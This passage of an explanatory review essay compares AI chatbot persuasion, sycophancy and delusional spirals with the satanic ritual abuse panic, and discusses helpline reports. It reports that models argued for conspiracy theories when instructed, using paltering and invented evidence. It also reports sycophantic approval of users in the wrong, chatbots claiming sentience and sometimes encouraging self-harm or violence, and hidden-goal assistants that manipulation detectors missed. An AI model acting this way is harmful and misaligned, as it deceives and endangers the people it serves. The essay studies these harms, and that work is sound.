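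Belief in mostly false theories rose even with the constraint. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that aircraft spray chemicals on the public could accurately say that some vapour trails last for hours and that governments have released substances from planes to make rain. The listener would still be worse informed if the chatbot left out why some trails last longer than others. Presenters at the police seminars on satanic crime had used real graffiti in much the same way.

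The chatbots did not need false claims to raise belief, even when the researchers allowed them. Most of the information the chatbots used to promote theories in the first three experiments was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. This agrees with the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which a truthful but selective chatbot still produced some delusional spirals.

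A truth constraint is thus a partial safeguard, because someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out of the instructions, unless the developer had built it into the model.

### Four models with the same instructions

The fourth experiment tested whether developers had done so. The researchers assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four leading models of early 2026, each with its developer's default safeguards. They again gave the models permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for the theory.

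| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to argue for the theory, but it argued against it in most of its conversations and refused outright in another 16 per cent. Its users ended up believing the theory less. The other three models argued for the theory as instructed, and raised belief in it more than GPT-4o had.

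The experiment shows that a developer can build a capable model that will not readily promote conspiracy theories, and that most developers had not done so. Newer models have come out since, so the ranking may no longer hold. The ranking also matters less for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to mislead others can choose whichever model complies.

Among the three compliant models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that making more false claims made a model more convincing.

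Using data from all four experiments, Costello and colleagues also found that people who said they trusted AI shifted their beliefs further in either direction, while frequent AI users shifted less. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

A false belief can do wide damage only if people pass it on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote the social media post they would publish about their theory, both before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The researchers counted participants as willing to post in favour of the theory if their post supported it and they rated their chance of sharing it above 50 per cent.

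Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Misleading conversations raised the share willing to post in favour by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini. Each of these rises could have been due to chance, even though the same conversations raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

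The likely explanation is that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Someone whose confidence in a theory rises from 50 to 70 per cent may still not want friends to see them endorse it, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who has just heard good reasons to doubt the theory has another reason to keep quiet.

The gap is encouraging, but it covers only one way of spreading a belief. During the panic, people shared their beliefs privately with therapists, pastors, police officers or other parents, often because they thought a child was in danger. That is a much stronger motive than wanting to post about the Moon landing. Nobody asked the participants whether they would mention the theory to a friend or report anyone to the authorities.

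The chatbots also argued only about whether the theory was true and were not instructed to urge people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in all, in which chatbots did try to get people to act. These chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence of a correlation between the chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. The size of a change in belief is therefore weak evidence of whether people will act.

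### Why more information persuades, and what it costs

A chatbot's persuasiveness seems to depend mainly on how much information it supplies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The researchers varied the model's size, training and strategy, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale.

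Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. On average, people moved 0.3 points more for each additional checkable claim.

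Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. They also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

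The false claims themselves do not appear to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of a chatbot making as many claims as it can, so a developer who trained a model only to be convincing could unintentionally make it less truthful.

People are poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had made things up. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared when the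 researchers limited the models to messages of human length, written at human speed.

Debunking relies on information too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features one at a time from debunking conversations with a chatbot. The full version lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. When the chatbot had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither halving the length of its replies nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference. A single message written for the individual had about 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect.

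In one variation, the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could detect only large differences. The chatbot was also arguing for the truth, so a warning might protect people better against a misleading one. But knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does not seem to protect people much by itself.

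### People who were unsure

Costello and colleagues chose undecided participants for the four conspiracy experiments so that they could fairly compare persuading people towards and away from belief. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a chatbot could convince a firm sceptic or make a believer more extreme.

Other experiments fill part of this gap for debunking. Participants in *Just the Facts* were mostly confident believers, with an average belief rating of about 81. In the second of its two experiments, a debunking conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a conversation about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. No comparable experiment seems to have tried to strengthen the beliefs of committed believers, and one would be hard to justify.

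Unsure people are also the ones who matter most when a scare begins. Many of the parents who received the police chief's letter about the McMartin preschool must have been unsure.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs at about that stage. In the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy. A chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts.

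Almost nothing was publicly known about the first gunman's motives, so the chatbot could refute little. It relied less on evidence than chatbots had when they debunked older theories. It stressed how much was unknown, asked people what would support their suspicions and pointed them towards credible sources. Somebody could have taken the same approach with the Manhattan Beach parents in September 1983, when nobody yet had evidence that the accusations were false.

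Evidence on whether this effect carried over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan, though people's general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

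Reflecting on a belief can also weaken it. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, people became less confident in a conspiracy theory after a chatbot questioned them about their reasons and doubts, but also after they reflected without one. Reflection also weakened belief in ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, so it may lower confidence in true beliefs as readily as in false ones. The most conspiracy-minded people did not change their minds.

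Reflecting on one's own theory probably explains little of the effect of debunking conversations. In *Just the Facts*, the people who discussed cats and dogs had also described their theory and the evidence for it in detail, but their belief in it hardly changed.

### Short conversations and fading effects

Researchers usually measure belief within minutes of the conversation, when its effect is strongest. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

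Most of the effect of one short conversation on a political opinion therefore wears off. Nobody knows how long people would keep believing a conspiracy theory that a chatbot had persuaded them of, because the researchers corrected it before the participants left. A person who returned to the same subject every evening might renew the effect each time. None of the experiments tested that, although delusional spirals usually involve many hours of conversation.

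### When nobody assigns the topic

In all of these persuasion experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations and chose their topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during everyday use of an assistant. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

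The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end of the study, other participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have shifted about 1 per cent of voters and the open argument about 21 per cent.

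The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. Passing remarks also had little effect. Even if the whole effect came from people who heard at least one such remark, their average effect would be only about 0.06 standard deviations.

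This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could quietly steer its users' views on any subject it chose. A chatbot that raised the subject more insistently would risk discovery. For example, in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

The result is much less reassuring about sycophancy, because Velez and colleagues' assistant had to wait for an opening and then argue against the user's view. With a sycophantic chatbot, the user raises the subject, returns to it as often as they like and hears agreement. A person who asks a chatbot about a suspicion they already have is probably most like the participants who were assigned a conversation, since they have in effect assigned it to themselves.

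Chatbots can also pursue harmful aims while answering everyday questions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for advice on matters such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as making the user rely on AI for emotional support or encouraging unnecessary spending. The researchers measured how much people's beliefs changed and ran existing manipulation detectors on the transcripts. The detectors' scores had little or no relation to the size of the change. A company that monitors chats for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that change beliefs the most.

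### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from research on sycophantic advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models approved of users' reported actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models' responses said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

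Two experiments with 1,604 people tested the effects of such approval. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told half of the chatbots to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

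After the live conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In the version published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and reach the same conclusion.

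The experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral group. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, so the experiment does not show how much approval alone did. But the sycophantic chatbot was realistic, since it approved of users' actions about as often as the leading commercial models did when the researchers checked.

Nobody in these experiments came to believe in a conspiracy, and the researchers measured intentions rather than actual apologies. But the situation they studied resembles part of the panic, when adults in therapy were deciding what to believe about their own relatives and some broke off contact. A listener who hears only one side of a family quarrel and approves of that side could make such a break more likely, even without inventing anything. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely than the critical one to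 mention the other person or their point of view.

Participants rated the answers of the chatbot that sided with them about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. This preference gives developers a reason to keep the flattery even if they dislike it. People were just as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair as the critical one, which suggests that they mistook agreement for an outside opinion.

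## Case reports and chat logs from chatbot users

In most of the persuasion and memory experiments, the researchers chose the topic and the conversation lasted a few minutes. People who say a chatbot harmed them have often talked to it for months about whatever they liked. Some have shared their logs, which record conversations outside an experiment, but only for people who came forward.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

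Jared Moore and colleagues gathered the logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* between September 2025 and January 2026. They invited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their conversations, and received more logs from the Human Line Project. Journalists referred some participants after confirming real-life events described in the logs. The team excluded logs with no signs of delusion and kept 19.

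The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Three participants account for 57 per cent of the messages. One of them exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots in 583 days, about 208 a day counting both sides. Percentages for the whole collection therefore mainly describe a few very heavy users. Where the model is known, 81 per cent of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 12 per cent from those with GPT-5.

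After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

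| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

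More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages had at least one of six signs of sycophancy. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as more than 70 per cent, perhaps because that figure is an average across participants. The definition is broad, since one of the six signs is summarising what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. Other examples are much harder to excuse, such as a chatbot telling a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

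Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent. They encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in 17 per cent. (One passage gives 17 per cent as the rate of encouragement, apparently by confusing the two figures.) One participant, who had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

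### How far to trust the coding

To check the model's work, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves. For each code, they took ten messages the model had marked and ten at random, and three people rated each message. The model agreed with the human majority 78 per cent of the time. Adjusted for chance, its agreement with people was 0.57, close to the 0.61 that people reached with one another.

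The model did worse on the randomly chosen messages. It applied the code to 49 of the 280, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those. It also missed six that people had marked, so it found 49 cases where people found 25. If the model overcounted this much across all the logs, the real rates would be about half the published ones, though the sample is too small to correct the rate for any single code. On whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the model agreed with people hardly more often than chance.

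Even if the true rate of delusional thinking were half the published rate, there would be many thousands of delusional messages. So the participants certainly had delusional conversations, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### One spiral, step by step

One participant's log, as Moore and colleagues summarise it, went through these stages:

1. The user and the chatbot discussed whether AI could be sentient.
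2. The user brought in evidence against the idea, including articles and accounts from people they knew.
3. The chatbot dismissed this evidence.
4. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented".
5. The chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger, because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

The user sensibly looked for other opinions, but this did not help because the user took them back to the chatbot and accepted its judgment of them. Unlike the simulated user in the Chandra model, this one had other sources, but the outcome was much the same. After the fifth step, the user would also see a denial from the company as part of the cover-up, just as believers in satanic cults saw the missing bodies.

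In another log, a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, and the user concluded that they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot praised the decision. Two of the 19 participants felt they needed to report their discoveries to some authority. A space agency can ignore such a report, but police have to investigate an allegation of child abuse.

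Some beliefs of this kind are tested early. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer who went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a fellow writer called Aven, but nobody came. A memory of something that happened forty years ago can't be tested this way, so it can last much longer without being contradicted.

The logs also contain many affectionate messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and said more affectionate things. The order of the messages alone is not enough to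 tell which explanation is right.

### Counting the cases

Other sources cover more cases in less detail. The Human Line Project had collected almost 300 reports by early 2026. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched psychiatrists' notes on a large sample of patients and found 38 whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Unlike the Human Line Project, the Danish team did not depend on people reporting complaints about chatbots. But a psychiatrist is unlikely to write about a chatbot that the patient never mentions, so the review probably missed some cases. All the patients were receiving psychiatric care, and some might have become worse without a chatbot.

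Companies can see far more conversations than appear in case reports and published chat logs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the program. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, but that figure describes ordinary use and does not measure harm.

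OpenAI's figure for psychosis, about 700 users per million, does not show that ChatGPT caused any cases. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times OpenAI's rate, and people with schizophrenia use chatbots too. Rare conditions are also hard to count automatically. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 flags would be false.

The chat logs have a more basic limitation, because the researchers selected people who reported harm and then kept only the logs that contained delusions. Without logs from heavy users who were not harmed, nobody can tell which features of these conversations were unusual. Sycophancy may not have been, since Cheng and colleagues found it in the 11 models they tested. It could still cause harm to some of the users exposed to it, but the 19 logs cannot show how much it raises the risk.

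A better study would compare users who developed delusions with users who did not, after similar hours with the same model. It would also need evidence of what both groups believed before they started. Companies have most of the chat logs, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records with researchers, including borderline cases in which no harm followed.

### Calls to a British helpline

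In the researchers' summaries, none of the 19 logs is about a newly remembered childhood crime. The nearest recent parallel to the ritual abuse panic comes from a telephone helpline. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT was driving a rise in reports of ritual abuse. The Irish Examiner also ran the article, under the title *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts*.

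The claim came from the National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), a charity that supports adult survivors. Gabrielle Shaw, its chief executive, described a "sustained rise" in reports over the previous 18 months. She said that in the last six months to a year, callers had begun to say that ChatGPT had referred them, and that people were using it as a form of therapy. Shaw said there were mixed feelings about this, but any route into support had to be a good thing.

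Shaw said that 1,310 of the charity's 36,700 calls over nine years, or 3.6 per cent, had mentioned organised ritual abuse. NAPAC had earlier reported that about 400 callers, or 3.5 per cent, disclosed ritual or organised abuse between October 2019 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That is 20 a month, compared with 12 a month over the nine years, but the charity may have counted differently, so this does not mean that reports have fallen. The published totals cannot show a recent rise either, and the charity gave no yearly figures or count of callers who mentioned ChatGPT.

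The timing also makes ChatGPT an unlikely sole cause. By Shaw's account, the rise began at least six months before callers started mentioning the program. NAPAC had noticed a general increase even earlier, in the same text that gave the 2019 to 2021 figures. Shaw also said that people knew more about the crime and where to get help, and in July 2025 the charity and the police had published a prominent report on it.

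### Elly Hanson's review

In that report, Elly Hanson, a clinical psychologist who has supported survivors of ritual abuse, reviewed the research. The charity commissioned it with the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Hydrant Programme, which helps British police forces with child protection. *The reality of organised ritual abuse* (Hanson, 2025) summarises its argument. At least 14 British cases have ended in convictions for child sexual abuse that involved ritual or supernatural themes, and nine of them had more than one perpetrator. The earliest dates from 1982. Hanson believes these cases are a small part of a much larger problem.

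The most recent case is strong evidence that such abuse happens. In 2025 a court in Glasgow sentenced seven people for abuse, mainly of three children whom they had terrorised with devil masks and other cruelties. The children had described the abuse to neighbours who were making sure they had enough to eat. Police then searched several properties and gathered medical evidence. Prosecutors dropped the witchcraft charges, though according to Hanson no evidence had emerged to contradict them.

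Hanson does not fully revive the 1980s theory. NAPAC's *New Report and Guidance on Organised Ritual Abuse* calls conspiracy stories about the subject a distraction with "no firm basis", and says that taking disclosures seriously must go together with professional investigation. It quotes a survivor who thought Satan was "very handy for terrifying small children". Jean La Fontaine found something similar in her three confirmed cases, in which men invented rituals to control the children they were abusing.

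Hanson thinks more abuse remains hidden than La Fontaine does. The main evidence for this hidden abuse is what survivors tell helplines, therapists and researchers. *Shining a light on Organised Ritual Abuse* (Hanson and Brown, 2026) also cites a 2013 survey of over 100 clinical psychologists, 38 per cent of whom had dealt with at least one case of satanic or ritual abuse. Most respondents found most such reports credible. But in Goodman's American survey, clinicians' belief in the ritual elements was unrelated to the evidence for them, so the psychologists' confidence adds little to the patients' accounts.

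Hanson also argues that many survivors went for long periods without knowing about their abuse because of dissociation, a way of mentally cutting off from unbearable experience. Most memory researchers doubt that the mind hides trauma in this way. The Glasgow children described recent abuse and did not need to recover memories of it. Convictions in cases like theirs therefore establish that adults sometimes use rituals to torment children, but they are weak evidence for memories that return decades later.

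The review is weakest on killings. Hanson writes that offenders' tricks, such as passing off a doll as a baby, may explain some survivors' memories of murder but not all. Gibbons writes in *Ritual abuse convictions are ‘tip of the iceberg’* that the report calls for police to take seriously the prospect of "multiple undetected homicides". A handful of hidden killings over several decades is far more plausible than the tens of thousands that Kenneth Lanning heard about, but each should still have left a missing person or some physical trace, and Hanson's public summaries do not mention any.

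Even the number 14 is open to dispute. Hanson includes the Broxtowe case in Nottinghamshire, where courts convicted ten adults of abusing twelve children of one extended family in the 1980s. Only the rituals are seriously in doubt. Some of the children spoke of witches, devils and animal sacrifice, and one of the convicted mothers later described similar parties from her own childhood. Hanson thinks writers have wrongly treated the case as a cautionary tale of satanic panic. A joint team of officials investigated the case at the time. According to the introduction to *The Jet Report*, the authorities decided not to publish the team's findings and forbade its members to discuss them. Meanwhile, social workers who had handled the case were free to promote their view at conferences around the country.

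### The sceptics

In *Recovering memories*, written in about 2021, Chris French, a psychologist and memory researcher at Goldsmiths in London, explains why he expects another panic. He had once shared the hope that the argument over repressed memory was finished. But a review by Henry Otgaar and colleagues put belief in repressed memories at 58 per cent, and found that it seemed to have grown among clinical psychologists since the 1990s. That conflicts with the decline Lawrence Patihis and colleagues reported in 2014.

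French also argues that experiments may understate the risk in therapy, where a therapist may tell a distressed patient that recovery depends on remembering. In a follow-up article, French argued that the panic had never really gone away. Both articles predate ChatGPT, so neither responds to the helpline's report, but the argument about therapy applies to any conversation that serves as therapy. Neither French nor Hanson has examined whether chatbots encourage users to search for forgotten abuse.

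*AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives* (2026), published by the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, responds to the British reports and raises the concern that Pagans could again become suspects. It also notes that no comparable trend has emerged in the United States, Canada or other countries. People there use the same chatbots, so if the chatbots alone were producing these memories, we would expect similar cases there too. Perhaps nobody elsewhere is counting, but the absence slightly favours an explanation specific to Britain, such as the publicity around the review.

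British courts have reached opposite conclusions about such allegations in Hampstead and Glasgow within ten years. *The Hampstead cult that wasn't* (Hewson, 2015) reports a High Court ruling on claims that a satanic cult in north London was murdering babies and abusing children. After an 11-day hearing, the judge found that the cult did not exist. Someone who believed or rejected every account by default would have been wrong about one of the two cases.

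Jon Brown, who wrote the second half of the article with Hanson, recommends that professionals meet disclosures with "open, informed belief" instead of scepticism. This is reasonable for a helpline volunteer, because the caller needs support and nobody is under arrest. But Brown addresses the advice to practitioners across all sectors, and it would be dangerous for a detective, since the investigators in the Michaels case also started from belief.

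### What would separate the explanations

Three explanations fit what Shaw described. Survivors of real abuse may finally be speaking about it, perhaps after first telling a chatbot without meeting shock. Long conversations with ChatGPT may have shaped memories that are partly or wholly false. Or people may simply be using ChatGPT instead of a search engine to find a telephone number. All three could be true of different callers, and each predicts different evidence.

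| Explanation | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| Real abuse, disclosed at last | Callers remembered the abuse before they used a chatbot, and police can corroborate as many of the new reports as of the old ones |
| Memories shaped in conversation | Ritual details enter the chat log only after the chatbot has suggested them or asked the user to picture a scene |
| A new route to the helpline | Referrals by chatbots rise for every kind of abuse, and ritual abuse keeps its share of about 3.5 per cent of calls |

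Some evidence already supports the idea of a new route. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that does not specialize in ritual abuse. It has also seen more people arrive from chatbots, and finds them more distressed than others. Referrals alone therefore don't show what people discussed before they made contact.

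The simplest check is for NAPAC to publish yearly counts, including how many callers reporting other kinds of abuse also came through ChatGPT. Suppose 1,000 callers in a year mention a chatbot. If about 35 of them report ritual abuse, the chatbot is probably just a new way for people to find the helpline. If 100 do, something else is happening, though not necessarily false memory. People whose stories others have disbelieved may prefer to tell a chatbot first, so a high share would fit both true and false reports.

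NAPAC's *Research Hub* says that the charity does not record calls, to protect confidentiality, so its files cannot show how a caller's account developed. But many callers will still have their chatbot conversations, and The Wild Hunt reports that some patients already bring transcripts to their therapists. ChatGPT's exported files give the time of each message. With the callers' consent, researchers could find the first mention of a ritual and see whether the user or the chatbot made it, which therapists' notes from the 1980s hardly ever allowed.

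Even a complete log would not show whether the abuse happened. A user who mentions robes before the chatbot does may have read about them the week before, and a detail that the chatbot suggests first may still be correct. Only corroboration is direct evidence of whether the report is true, and after forty years there may be none.

Researchers can test the chatbots without involving any survivors. They could write to each popular model as an invented user with nightmares, gaps in childhood memory and an unexplained fear of a relative, then count how often it suggests forgotten abuse, mentions rituals or invites the user to imagine a scene. If the models almost never do any of these things, they are much less likely to be shaping many memories. Frequent instances would make it urgent to examine the callers' chat logs.

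Police figures are unlikely to help soon. Forces now use a single category, with no legal definition, for witchcraft, spirit possession and ritualistic abuse. According to Barnardo's *Witchcraft, Spirit Possession and Ritualistic Abuse (WSPRA)* (2026), it includes abuse that follows from belief in demons or the evil eye, and threats of supernatural harm that traffickers use to control victims. Some of this is well documented and has nothing to do with satanic groups. Forces are also training officers to recognise it, and ESCB's *Witchcraft, spirit possession and ritualistic abuse (WSPRA) in serious case reviews* (2026) describes a similar briefing for other professionals, so recorded cases will probably increase whether or not the abuse does. A journalist who called the whole category ritual abuse would repeat the mistake that doubled the apparent number of satanic cases in Goodman's survey.

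### Spiralism and whether private beliefs converge

Separate conversations with chatbots could produce a shared story if the models' responses to many users tended toward the same ideas. A mystical movement among chatbot users is a partial test of this.

From about the spring of 2025, many people, mostly users of GPT-4o, came to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a conscious being and that they shared a mission with it. The chatbots wrote in a similar style, often mentioning spirals, "recursion" and "resonance", and the loose set of beliefs became known as spiralism. Adele Lopez collected examples from Reddit for a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong and found many people who seemed to have arrived at these beliefs separately. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the believers.

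Every participant in the 19 logs discussed awakening, consciousness or related mystical themes with a chatbot at least four times, and in all but one log the chatbot represented itself as sentient. The details varied much more. One user believed in faster-than-light travel, another believed that hair is an antenna for consciousness, and a third worked with the chatbot on something called Stillness Wave Theory. One tried to found a church. The users seem to have supplied most of these details, while the idea of an awakening machine recurred across users.

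The best evidence that this idea comes from the models is a 2025 Anthropic test that involved no users. Two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely to each other, almost always turned to consciousness and often went on to spiritual unity. Claude and GPT-4o come from different companies, but both learned from enormous collections of text that include a century of stories about machines that become conscious.

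But the users were not fully independent. Many posted their conversations online, and some shared prompts meant to awaken the same personality in other people's chatbots. In one of the 19 logs, a user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's character and pasted it into conversation after conversation. Someone who had copied such a prompt from Reddit would produce a matching story for the same reason Lanning's witnesses did. To count how many users arrived at the story independently, researchers would need dated logs from people who had not yet read about spiralism. The Human Line Project's members are not ideal for this because they talk to one another.

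Spiralism is therefore good evidence that one model can lead many strangers towards a similar belief, but weaker evidence of how many reached it independently. The belief also concerns the chatbot itself, which comes up naturally in long conversations with one. Nobody has shown that the models have a similar tendency when users ask why they are afraid of their fathers.

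## Evidence on scale: whether private beliefs become shared ones

Spiralism, a belief about chatbots, drew in an unknown number of people. The ritual abuse panic was much larger, and institutions acted on it. Evidence on whether AI could produce anything similar comes from opinion polls, comparisons of different models' answers, a few field studies and some mistakes by officials.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

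OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and the company has since raised the figure to 1.2 billion. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI concedes in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

Polls avoid double counting, but their estimates differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February and report in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week. That poll took place only three months later, so the gap probably comes mostly from question wording and the choice of respondents.

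Looking things up is the most common use of chatbots. In the Pew survey, about four in ten adults used them to search for information and 13 per cent to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, which is more than use chatbots. These summaries can show much the same text to everyone who types the same question, though unlike chatbots they cannot flatter someone for months.

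The use that most resembles therapy is harder to measure because pollsters define it differently. The table compares Pew's figure with figures from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), a British survey described in Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025).

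| Source | What it counted | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Emotional support | American adults | 10% |
| Elon University | Significant emotional or social interactions | American adults who use the internet | 27% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | Regular users in the UK | 31% |
| eWeek | Emotional support, companionship or social interaction | People in the UK | 33% |

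Frequent users matter most for delusional spirals. According to the AI Security Institute, nearly 10 per cent of people used AI for emotional purposes weekly, and 4 per cent did so daily.

Even Pew's figure, the lowest in the table, amounts to roughly 26 million Americans. If one in 10,000 of them came to hold the same false belief about a relative, that would be 2,600 people, enough to occupy many police forces. Yet a poll of 5,000 adults would probably not include any of them. Polls can therefore show that the audience is large enough for a panic, but they could easily miss the start of one.

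### Trust in the answers

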